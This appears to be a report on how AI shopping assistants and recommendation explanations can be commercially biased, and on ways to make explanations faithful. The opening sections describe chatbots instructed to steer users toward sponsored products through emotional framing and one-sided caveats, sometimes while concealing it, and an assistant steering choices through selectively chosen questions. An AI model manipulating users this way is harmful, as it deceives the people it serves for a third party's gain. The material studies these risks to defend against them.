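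Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot powered by one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants who noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Shopping condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
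|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the large increase came from the instruction to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive.

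The instruction to conceal made the chatbot less persuasive, because the chatbot used fewer of its techniques. It still led almost twice as many people to a sponsored book as the search page did, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias.

The chatbots rarely lied to promote sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues compared the persuading chatbot's descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's personal tastes were 65 points more common. Fabrications were only 3 points more common. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unsponsored books.

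Raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly were the techniques most closely associated with a sponsored choice. The study didn't assign these techniques at random, so it can't show that they caused the choices. But the pattern fits the hotel example, where a site could promote Hotel A by describing it warmly and noting that Hotel B has a small lobby, even if both descriptions were accurate. Restricting the generator to facts with a reliable source would remove the fabrications but leave most of the persuasion.

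Participants could also exchange their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so the persuaded readers seemed to value their choices about as much as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues call this a modest change, but the sponsorship apparently mattered to roughly one in seven of the people who had first kept their book.

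### What a "Sponsored" label can do

Disclosing the sponsorship with an advance warning and labels had little effect on choices. With disclosure, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart.

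Some people miss advertising labels. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe their experiment, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that hid advertisements in its replies, or one that labelled them. Half of those who saw labelled advertisements reported noticing no advertising language in the replies. The advertisements made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred the replies containing them and found those replies friendlier and more helpful.

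Salvi and colleagues suggest that others may see the label and still not connect it with the chatbot's advice. In their study, the labels marked the sponsored books, but the chatbot still wrote longer, warmer descriptions of them and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the researchers explained the whole arrangement, participants who had seen the labels were just as likely to give up their book as those who hadn't, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

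A customer who sees "Sponsored" beside Hotel A learns that money is involved, but not that the money put the hotel first, or that Hotel B has a better guest rating and price. If the label stands next to "first because of its excellent guest rating", the customer may reasonably conclude that the rating decided the order and that the payment was incidental. An explanation such as "Hotel A is above Hotel B because it pays us a higher commission" would be harder to misread. None of these experiments tested such an explanation, so it is unknown whether it would change more choices than a label does.

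Disclosure also matters when it wouldn't change anyone's choice, because an explanation that names the rating but omits the decisive payment is misleading about the ranking even if every customer would have booked Hotel A anyway. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels and warnings appear necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendation from commercial aims, having outsiders audit the instructions companies give their models, and limiting the persuasive techniques shopping assistants may use.

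The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, so the 61.2% figure shows what current models can do for a company that wants this, not how often shopping assistants behave this way. The neutral chatbot's 26.8% is a better guide to an assistant that merely lists sponsored items first. Wu and colleagues gave gentler instructions, but still told the models to favour certain airlines. None of the three studies examined the instructions that real shops give their assistants.

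### Keeping advertising apart from answers

Companies already sell advertising in chatbots. According to Tang and Shin, Microsoft began showing advertisements in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026. The trial reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that the industry had earlier described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

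Tang and Shin reported in May 2026 that OpenAI has said it will not let advertisements alter ChatGPT's replies. This is a stronger commitment than labelling advertisements. If payment doesn't affect which products the assistant recommends, a faithful explanation can leave it out. But a customer can't confirm from a single reply that the system works this way. Tang and Shin think personalised advertisements inside the replies are only a step away.

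The separation would also have to cover the questions that an assistant asks before the final choice. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how a sponsor could use them to influence a recommendation. Suppose a shopper for headphones cares most about battery life, then comfort, then sound. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, its rival has the longer battery life, and the two sound equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than sound. The shopper truthfully says yes, and a separate recommender with no information about the sponsor picks the more comfortable pair.

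Li tested this in 40 simulated cases. The recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to help the sponsor. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but asked the model to remain helpful, had no effect. The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, and the model was explicitly told to ask the harmful questions, so the test shows only that recommendations can be steered this way.

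The resulting explanation, "Recommended because you value comfort over sound", would be hard to fault because it is true of the shopper and correctly describes what the recommender used. In a sample of 20 such cases, an AI judge found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but it detected the one-sided questions when it assessed the whole conversation. An audit that starts at the ranker would miss the payment, because the payment had already influenced the questions.

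Sellers can also use the text of their listings to influence an assistant without paying the site. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured this influence by adding a sentence to one of two closely matched products and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When prices were equal, six of the sentences and framings tested each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time. The price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so some were worth far more to the seller than others.

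One sentence in the study was "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." A claim like this could be a real reason for a product's ranking and still be false, as could a motorway hotel's claim to be quiet.

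## Deciding which facts and reasons may be stated

A booking site can decide much of what an explanation will say before a generator writes it, by listing approved facts and forbidding the generator to use any others. *CARA* (2026), a system that answers questions about products, does this in its prompt. The language model must take its facts only from the supplied product data. It may not add a feature just because products of that type usually have it, and it may not state facts about the user.

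Rules against false statements don't ensure that an explanation gives the ranker's real reason for choosing a product. The explanation prompt in *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) forbids made-up functions, materials and brand attributes. But the model receives only the user's interest, the date and information about the item, with nothing about the ranking, so it could follow every rule and still invent a reason. In their overview of remedies, Maes and colleagues credit external knowledge with improving only factuality, and explanation methods such as SHAP, which examine the ranker, with improving both factuality and faithfulness.

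To prevent both failures, a list therefore has to record where each fact came from and how that fact affected the ranking.

### The approved-fact record

For Hotel A, three of the records might look like this:

| Field | Guest rating | Beach | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Guests rate the hotel 8 out of 10 | The hotel stands on a beach | The hotel pays the site a higher commission than Hotels B and C |
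| Value | 0.80 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Source | Reviews by guests who booked on the site | The hotel's listing, checked against a map | The hotels' contracts |
| Date | Today | March 2026 | Today |
| Expiry | Next recalculation | March 2028 | Any change in the three commissions |
| Can the reader check it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it reveal anything private? | No | No | Yes, business terms |
| Did the ranker use it? | Yes | No | Yes |
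| Effect on Hotel A's position | None | None | Up from third to first |

Each statement should make a single claim. Kabongo and Guigue split reviews into statements of this kind. "Excellent guest rating and beach location" would need two records, because either half could be wrong on its own. Storing the rating's value separately also makes it possible to check the word "excellent". If the site reserves that word for ratings of 9 and above, Hotel A's rating is too low for it.

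Facts need different expiry dates because they change at different rates. A hotel's distance from the beach rarely changes, but a room can sell out in a minute. For claims about a hotel's popularity, the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Principles for businesses offering online accommodation booking services* require a site without live data to write "in the last X minutes" rather than "right now". The site's own data must also support the claim.

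The last two fields describe one ranking, not the hotel, so the site has to fill them in again each time it ranks. The CMA's principles provide a precedent for the source and date fields. The two ranking fields, and keeping all nine fields together, follow from the argument that a true fact may have had no effect on the order.

### Two gates

The generator may mention a fact if it is true and current. It may put the fact after the word "because" only if the fact also raised the item's position in the ranking.

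One way to apply the second gate is to remove the factor for every hotel, rank again and see whether this hotel falls.

| Fact | Position now | Position without the factor | May follow "because"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A stands on a beach | First | First | No |
| Guests rate Hotel A 8 out of 10 | First | First | No |
| Hotel A pays a higher commission | First | Third | Yes |
| Guests rate Hotel B 9 out of 10 | Second | Third | Yes |
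| Hotel C is much cheaper than comparable hotels | Third | Third | No |

The site may say "Hotel B is second because guests rate it 9 out of 10", since the rating is verified and affects the hotel's rank. Hotel C's low price adds to its score, but the hotel would be last even without that addition, so the site may use the price to describe the hotel but not to explain its rank.

Like overlapping inputs, some interacting factors have to be tested together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty.

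*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026) presents PROVE-REC, a recommender with a similar pair of checks. The first tests whether a claim about the user's preferences depends on the past behaviour it cites, and the second tests whether the claim contributes to the recommendation. On the first check, claims depended more on the cited behaviour than on other evidence in 67% to 77% of tests, compared with about half for a simpler system. PROVE-REC's claims therefore failed in 23% to 33% of these tests, even though its designers had trained it to pass.

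### When the real reason is missing from the list

Suppose the company refuses to approve commission as a reason and uses a looser second gate. A fact passes this gate if the ranker used it and it lifted the hotel's score above the average. Of Hotel A's remaining facts, only the guest rating passes, because it is slightly above average.

The generator now has only one approved reason, so it writes "Hotel A is first because of its guest rating." The rating is accurate and the ranker used it, but Hotel A would still be first without it. The sentence is therefore factual but unfaithful to the real reason for the ranking. The approved list made this error more likely by excluding the true reason and leaving only a weaker one.

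The stricter test also rules out the rating, so no reason remains. This is the right result because the site must then choose openly between naming the commission and giving no reason.

### Reason codes in credit scoring

US lenders have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a lender turns down an application, it has to tell the applicant the principal reasons, often using reason codes, which are standard phrases tied to factors in its scoring system. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out how to choose the reasons.

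The scoring system awards points for each factor, such as length of residence. One accepted method for choosing which reasons to report is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then select the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. Another uses the average among all applicants. According to the guidance, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

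The same method can find strengths instead of shortfalls. Measured against the three-hotel average, Hotel A's largest strength is its commission. A lender could not leave out such a factor, because the guidance does not allow a notice to omit any principal reason, even one that might look odd to the applicant, such as "age of automobile".

If an application passes the scoring stage but fails a separate review, the reasons given for rejecting it must come from the review. By analogy, if a booking site moves a hotel up after scoring because it is new, the site should give that as the reason, whatever the hotel's score was.

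The regulation also covers reasons that are missing from the checklist on its sample forms. BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, quotes its warning that lenders can't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". A lender that counts only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". "First because of its guest rating" is the same mistake, since the generator can't give commission as a reason and gives the closest one available. The regulation's remedy, in the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, is to add the missing reason to the form.

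The rules still leave some choices to lenders. Shanklin and colleagues examine a selection method by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which ranks factors by their Shapley values. They imagine an applicant who has a short credit history and is using most of the available credit. Together these two factors raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

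The credit rules are too lenient to copy in one respect, because they allow "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that an applicant may not be able to tell whether such a figure was too high or too low. "Because of its price" is just as unclear for a hotel, so the record needs a direction, such as whether the price was high or low.

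### Four sentences for Hotel A

The site has four ways to avoid the false explanation of Hotel A's position:

| Remedy | Text beside Hotel A |
|---|---|
| Approve the commission as a reason | "Hotel A is first because it pays us a higher commission than Hotels B and C." |
| Name the category, without the amount | "Hotel A is first because of what it pays us." |
| Drop the causal wording | "Guests rate Hotel A 8 out of 10, and it stands on a beach." |
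| Use the fallback | "Hotel A has a room on your dates. We don't give a reason for its position." |

Only the first explanation shows how Hotel A differs from its rivals, but it also reveals that Hotels B and C pay less, which they may not want the public to know. The second explanation does not reveal this and still identifies the payment as the cause.

A category can easily be too broad. In guidance it has since withdrawn, the CFPB gave the example of a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general a reason, and the lender would need to say which behaviour counted against the customer. By the same reasoning, "commercial factors" would be too vague for Hotel A.

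A broad category can also hide uncertainty about the cause. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a large Shapley value for a group of credit-card data doesn't show whether the problem was heavy use, a high balance or a low limit. Booking.com's *How we work* lists several commercial influences on a hotel's position, including the commission, how quickly the hotel pays it and membership of a partner programme. A site that calculated only one value for all of these influences could not tell which had changed the hotel's position.

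The third remedy turns the text into a description, and both facts pass the first gate, but readers may still infer the missing "because". In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) showed people sentences with invented names, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben". Even when participants could answer that neither directly caused the other, 47% of the answers were causal. *Form and function* cites evidence that readers assume a causal link between statements by default, and that newspaper writers seldom state such links.

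None of this research used hotel listings, so the effect there could be stronger or weaker, but a guest rating printed beside the words "Our top pick" looks very much like a reason. Placing the rating under a neutral heading such as "About this hotel", away from the position number, would make it look less like one. A booking company might prefer the ambiguity. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* describes researchers who avoid causal words but still rely on readers to infer a cause, and can fall back on the literal wording if anyone objects. A booking company could do the same by pointing out that it never wrote "because".

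The fallback is the least informative of the four, and its rules follow from the argument, not from a published standard. It shouldn't praise the hotel or mention one factor as an example, since readers would take that factor for the reason. It should also state that it gives no reason. On its own, "Hotel A has a room on your dates" would mislead, because the other two hotels also have rooms. The company should count how often the fallback appears. If most hotels get it, the approved list is probably missing the factors that drive the ranking.

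A site that won't disclose the payment should therefore use the fallback, perhaps with the description under its own heading. The description alone leads too many readers to infer the wrong cause of the ranking.

### Only what the reader can check

A company could avoid the question of commission by limiting explanations to public features, such as price, average rating and distance from the beach. There is a reasonable case for this, since readers can check these features themselves and the explanations reveal nothing about their browsing or purchases. Barocas and colleagues add that highlighting a few features lets a business protect its trade secrets and makes the model harder to game. If hotels knew that a certain style of photograph raised their ranking, they would all adopt it, and the photographs would become less useful for ranking.

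Secrecy is a weak reason for not disclosing that commission affects a ranking, because some booking sites already disclose this without revealing weights or amounts. MoneySavingExpert (2019) checked 14 hotel booking sites and found that eight took commercial factors into account. Agoda's site warned that "commission earned affects the order of your results". According to Travolution's *Site issues warning to travel bookers to be aware of practice*, Ebookers told customers that among similar offers, the one that earned it more would appear higher. However, these notices describe the whole list, so customers can't tell from them whether commission changed a particular hotel's position.

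The main objection is that public features may have little to do with the order. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do ranking boosts harm consumers and competition?* (2023) analysed 443,232 search results collected from one large travel site in 2020. Price showed no clear relation to position, and the correlation between review score and position was only 0.06. About 37% of hotels paid a higher commission for a permanent boost, and these hotels filled 85.5% of the places on the first page. The authority estimated that a typical hotel in a large city would rise from 397th place to 114th with both a permanent and a temporary boost.

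Clicks or bookings may explain part of the pattern, but the authority had no data on them. The number of reviews, which is also public, did track position, with more reviews tending to go with a place nearer the top (a correlation of −0.47 with position number). But on a site like this, an explanation that could cite only price and review score would usually have to give an invented reason or none.

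A long list of public features makes the problem worse, because almost every hotel does well on something. Hotel A has a beach, Hotel B has a high rating and Hotel C has a low price. If the generator is allowed to cite whichever feature makes each hotel look best, it can make any ranking look sensible, including one based on how much each hotel paid the site.

Shanklin and colleagues warn that without a duty to give faithful explanations, a lender could state an innocuous reason for a decision when the real one was a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Barocas and colleagues argue more broadly that whoever chooses which factors to disclose gains power over the reader and may use it for their own benefit.

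In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected the Facebook advertisements that 201 people saw, along with the text under "Why am I seeing this ad?". Most of the explanations for evidently local advertisements didn't mention a specific location. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Facebook built these explanations around categories that advertisers used to choose by hand, whereas AI now does much of the choosing, but they couldn't inspect the system to confirm this. If they are right, Facebook hadn't updated its list of permitted reasons to match changes in the ranker.

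Public features are still the best material for description, and they make good reasons when they pass the second gate, as Hotel B's rating does. The rule causes harm when it lets a site give a public feature as the reason for an order that a private factor decided. In that case, the site should name the private factor's category or use the fallback.

### Inferences about the user

Some true reasons would hurt or expose the person reading them. Castleman and Korolova cite women who were distressed by advertisements about pregnancy and children's health and could not make them stop. "Recommended because you are pregnant" could state a verified fact and the real reason for the ranking, and still be terrible to show on a screen that other people may see.

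A site can reduce the risk by citing what the user did instead of what the system inferred. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) examined 5.5 million interests that Facebook had assigned to its users and found six kinds of reason for them. Some were specific actions, such as liking a page or installing an app. The vaguest was only that Facebook thought the interest might be relevant, based on the user's activity. "Because you filtered for step-free rooms" is more respectful than "because you use a wheelchair", and more accurate, since the user may have been booking for someone else.

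Sometimes the action reveals as much as the inference. The generator should then leave the action out, but it shouldn't cite a harmless public feature instead, because that would be another invented reason. It can use the fallback and let the user open the details privately. If a company finds a reason too sensitive to show, it might also ask whether the ranker should use it at all.

### Comparisons, old data and sellers' claims

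"Best value" needs its own record, with a definition and a list of the hotels compared. Of the three hotels, C is the best value by price alone, while B is the best value if the site combines rating and price using the weights in its formula. A is not the best value by either measure. The travel site momondo defines "Best" for flights as a trade-off between price and convenience that takes account of factors such as duration.

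A word like "best" can conceal a payment if the site doesn't define it. Trivago told consumers it would help them find the best deal on a hotel. *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, a statement from Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, describes how Trivago's algorithm gave significant weight to the fees booking sites paid for each click. In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was more expensive than an available alternative. Trivago also displayed the price of a standard room next to a crossed-out price that was often for a luxury room. The CMA's principles allow a site to present a comparison with another site's offer as a discount if the dates, room types and booking conditions match, or if the site clearly points out the differences.

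Comparative claims go out of date quickly, because a change at any of the hotels can make them false. When data is old, an explanation can also give the real reason for a ranking but state a fact that is no longer true. Suppose a hotel rises in the list because of a low price at noon, then doubles its price at one o'clock. "Higher because of its low price" still explains the ranking correctly, but the price is no longer low. The site should keep the price the ranker used alongside the current one, and rank again or withdraw the sentence when the two differ.

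Sellers supply much of the data and have an interest in making their products look good. Booking.com doesn't review hotels' star ratings, but it asks for proof if it learns that one is wrong. The CMA expects sites to check the discounts that hotels set, through audits or other technical means. *SafeGEO* (2026), which studies how sellers' text can manipulate shopping assistants, includes a prompt that tells the assistant to label each claim as supported, contradicted, unverified or in need of verification, and to cite the lines that justify the label. The approved-fact record could store the same labels, so that only supported claims pass the first gate as plain facts.

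These checks have to happen before a claim enters the list. *CARA* instructs the model not to question the data it receives, so any error in the data would appear in the text. An unverified claim can still be included if the text attributes it to its source. The ranker moved the motorway hotel up because its owner calls it quiet, so the site could write, "This hotel is higher because its owner lists it as quiet. We have not checked this."

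## Turning approved facts into text

A booking site may publish "Hotel B is second because guests rate it 9 out of 10", since the rating is verified and is a real reason for the ranking. The site needs a sentence like this for every hotel in every search. Methods for producing them range from software that fills the blanks in a fixed sentence to a language model that writes freely about a set of reviews. Looser methods produce livelier text, but they give the generator more chances to change a checked fact or reason.

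| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Approved facts | The same sentence with different facts | The wrong condition can trigger it |
| Choice from a stock | Finished statements about the item | One or more statements, word for word | The statement may have no link to the ranking |
| Fixed fields | Approved reasons and a list of permitted entries | A form that software turns into a sentence | An open field lets in new claims |
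| Rewording | A short list of factors from the ranker | A new sentence | The model can reverse or embellish a factor |
| Free writing over reviews | Passages from reviews | New text about the item | Guests' opinions replace the ranker's reasons |

### Fixed templates

The template for Hotel B could be "[Hotel] is [position] because guests rate it [rating] out of 10." Software copies the name, position and rating from the site's records, so the text can't include an unapproved claim. Early explainable recommenders worked this way, and Sani and colleagues say they were strongly connected to the ranker's logic.

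A template can still give an invented reason if the wrong condition triggers it. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, wrote templates for a music recommender that finds users with similar listening habits. If the user often played the recommended artist, the template gave this as the reason and added that similar users enjoyed the track. Those plays may have helped determine which users counted as similar, but the trigger checked only the user's history, so the template appeared whether or not they did. The trigger for Hotel B's template should therefore be the second gate, which tests whether the rating raised the hotel's position.

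Hotel C needs different wording because its guest rating lowered its rank. It would be second if the ranker ignored guest ratings. "Hotel C is below Hotel B because guests rate it lower" is clearer than "Hotel C is third because guests rate it 6 out of 10", which is correct, but a reader may not realise that the rating counted against the hotel.

People tend to find templates dull. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025), nine experts and eleven laypeople compared template replies with a language model's replies to the same questions about credit and diabetes predictions. The experts rated the templates higher for factual correctness (4.54 out of 5 against 3.82) but lower for usefulness (2.94 against 4.19). The laypeople's ratings for correctness did not differ significantly. Both groups generally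 preferred the language model's replies. Some of the templates were technical and clumsy, so better-written ones might have narrowed the gap.

### Choosing from a stock of statements

A site can also store finished statements and choose among them. Kabongo and colleagues set three requirements for these statements. Each statement must be explanatory, which rules out remarks like "the product arrived while I was on vacation". It must be atomic, so "fun and easy to use" becomes two statements. It must also be unique, so "the product is fun" and "the product is enjoyable" count as one.

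For the STAR benchmark, one language model extracted statements from Amazon reviews and a second removed those that broke the rules. People who checked samples judged 92–96% of the remaining statements explanatory and 81–94% atomic, depending on the product category. Merging paraphrases then reduced the number of statements by 40–55%.

In the benchmark, a program ranks the statements for a given user and product. A statement counts as correct if it appears in that user's review of the product. In the global version, the program chooses from every statement in the category, about 229,000 for beauty products and 556,000 for sports equipment, so it can select a statement that no one has made about the product. In the item-level version, it chooses only from statements in reviews of that product, an average of 42 to 65.

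ExpGCN, a specialised model that learns from links between users, products and statements, did best in the global version. In the item-level version, simply ranking statements by how often they appeared in the user's earlier reviews matched or beat it. The table gives item-level NDCG scores for the top ten statements.

| Category | Random order | Most common for the product | Most common for the user | ExpGCN |
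|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.270 | 0.186 |
| Clothes | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
| Beauty | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Sports | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

People seem to repeat themselves, so someone who often calls toys sturdy will probably do so again. Choosing the product's most common statements did worse than choosing at random, probably because many correct statements appear in only one review of the product, so they had no earlier count and ranked at the bottom.

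Kabongo and colleagues argue that choosing from existing statements eliminates made-up claims by construction. The choosing step introduces none, but the statements themselves can contain errors. In one of their examples of faulty extraction, the statements from a single review describe a product as suitable for children aged three to five, too difficult for a three-year-old and too easy for a five-year-old. Even a correctly extracted statement is only a customer's opinion, so the site should attribute it to the customer.

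STAR scores, like Kabongo and Guigue's precision figures, measure how well a program predicts a customer's review, not whether a statement is linked to the ranking. To explain rankings, a site would need to write statements about its ranking factors and use the second gate to choose among them.

### Filling fixed fields

A language model can also fill in a form that software turns into text. Suppose a customer asks why Hotel B ranks above the cheaper hotel. The model enters "Hotel C" as the hotel to compare, "guest rating" as the deciding factor and "higher" as its direction. The software then prints "Hotel B is above Hotel C because guests rate it more highly."

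Here the model identifies the hotel the customer means, and the software controls the wording. The software can also reject wrong entries. If the model enters "Hotel A", the software finds that B isn't ranked above A and requests another entry.

The protection does not cover fields that accept free text. Kabongo and colleagues describe early templates that combined product features with opinion words. An opinion field would let the model call Hotel A's rating "excellent" again. A field for why the hotel suits the guest would be riskier, because the model could invent a reason, such as a honeymoon. Each field that affects the published text therefore needs a list of permitted entries.

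### FIRE: rewording the ranker's features

FIRE, the system by Sani and colleagues, lets a language model write the whole sentence but gives it features that influenced the prediction. It works in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads past reviews and extracts what each user needed and which feature of the item met or failed that need. From "nice selection of hot and cold dishes", it extracts a desire for variety and the feature "diverse food offerings".
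2. Software groups similar phrases, and the language model names each group.
3. For each group, the system counts the mentions in the user's or item's past reviews and adds up the ratings that came with them.
4. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.
5. Shapley values show which groups had the most influence on the prediction.
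6. GPT-4.1 mini receives the names of up to five of these groups and the predicted opinion, and writes 20 to 30 words linking a need to a feature.

FIRE's predictions had weighted F1 scores of 0.73 on TripAdvisor hotels, 0.72 on Amazon films and 0.65 on Yelp restaurants. The best of the six rival systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. These scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false predictions. Most reviews are positive, so a program that always predicted "positive" would score about 0.69, 0.55 and 0.60. FIRE uses readable inputs with little or no loss of accuracy compared with its rivals.

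FIRE predicts only a guest's opinion of a hotel, so its explanations can show why the system predicts that the guest will like Hotel A, but not why Hotel A ranks above Hotel B.

The direction of each group's effect may also be lost between steps 5 and 6. FIRE picks the groups with the largest Shapley values regardless of sign, so it can include a group that lowered the prediction. Sani and colleagues say the prompt contains the groups' names, the predicted opinion and the desired structure. Unless the prompt also gives each group's direction, the model lacks the information to identify which groups raised the prediction. If poor service lowered the prediction for a hotel the guest is still expected to like, the model could easily present "reliable service" as a strength.

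Sani and colleagues tested the explanations against the user's own review. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned the need and the feature found in that review. The table compares FIRE with six other systems, including PRAG, Xie and colleagues' generator that retrieves past reviews. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Data | Need: FIRE | Need: PRAG | Need: others | Feature: FIRE | Feature: PRAG | Feature: others |
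|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Amazon | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.24–0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Yelp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.15–0.19 |

FIRE did best overall, though PRAG tied with it on needs and beat it on features in the Yelp data. Sani and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of faithfulness, but they compared the explanations with the review, not with the Shapley values in step 5. The scores therefore do not measure how often the wording matched the features the model received.

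The instruction to link a need to a feature can cause errors too. If every influential group concerns the user, the model has no item feature to cite. In other cases it has both a need and a feature but links them badly. One explanation describes a hotel's attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as "perfectly matching your expectations for quality and convenient dining". Bathrooms have little to do with dining, and Shapley values can't show that a match is perfect.

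### How accurately language models retell attributions

Other researchers have tested the wording by giving a language model a table of attributions and comparing its text with the table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had four models explain predictions about football awards, credit risk and school results. Each text covered the four most important factors. The models correctly stated a factor's direction (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) at least 96% of the time. They put the factors in the right order of importance 82–98% of the time, depending on the model and the run. People given the same task were right 97–98% of the time on direction and 94–97% on order.

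The models did much worse when the table contradicted common sense. The researchers reversed every direction, so that a table might show past failures helping a student pass. Depending on the model, the generated text gave the more plausible direction instead of the one in the table in 15–31% of cases. This is a serious problem for explaining a ranker, because an accurate explanation sometimes has to give a reason that sounds odd.

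Real attributions can cause the same error. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as a rejected loan or a denied promotion. Each model received the three most influential factors. The table gives the percentage of stated values, directions and ranks that were correct.

| Model | Value | Direction | Order |
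|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

The two smallest models rarely got the numbers wrong, but they often got the direction wrong, confusing whether a factor helped or hurt the person. In 86% of direction errors, a model presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having one to five years of work experience always helped employees in one dataset, but GPT-4o mini presented it as hurting them in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, the model gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

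In a third of the school cases, none of the three factors supported the decision. In these cases, Mistral's two models often presented a strength as a risk. Some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed "challenges in the past". A model explaining why Hotel A ranks first could make the opposite mistake and present the hotel's price as a strength, although price reduced its lead over Hotel B.

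A rule in the prompt didn't always keep out irrelevant facts. Although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used the students' health, GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its texts for students in poorer health, compared with 2% for the others. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. A site that adds "Hotel A stands on a beach (not used in the ranking)" to its prompt takes a similar risk, so it would be safer to leave the beach out.

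*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit case in which the generated text reversed three of four checkable claims. The text listed a borrower's age, income and plan to fund a business as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. The text was fluent and gave the correct overall risk level, so a quick reading wouldn't have revealed the errors.

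The format of the input also seems to matter. In Feustel and colleagues' study, experts rated the language model's accounts of Shapley values at 2.35 for factual correctness, against 4.55 for the templates. The researchers had flipped the axis of a bar chart to make it easier for people to read, and the model sometimes ignored their description of the change. When the input was a written argument, the model scored 4.60 and the template 4.52. The raters often disagreed about correctness and the samples were small, but the results suggest giving the model a statement such as "the rating raised Hotel B's position" instead of a signed number.

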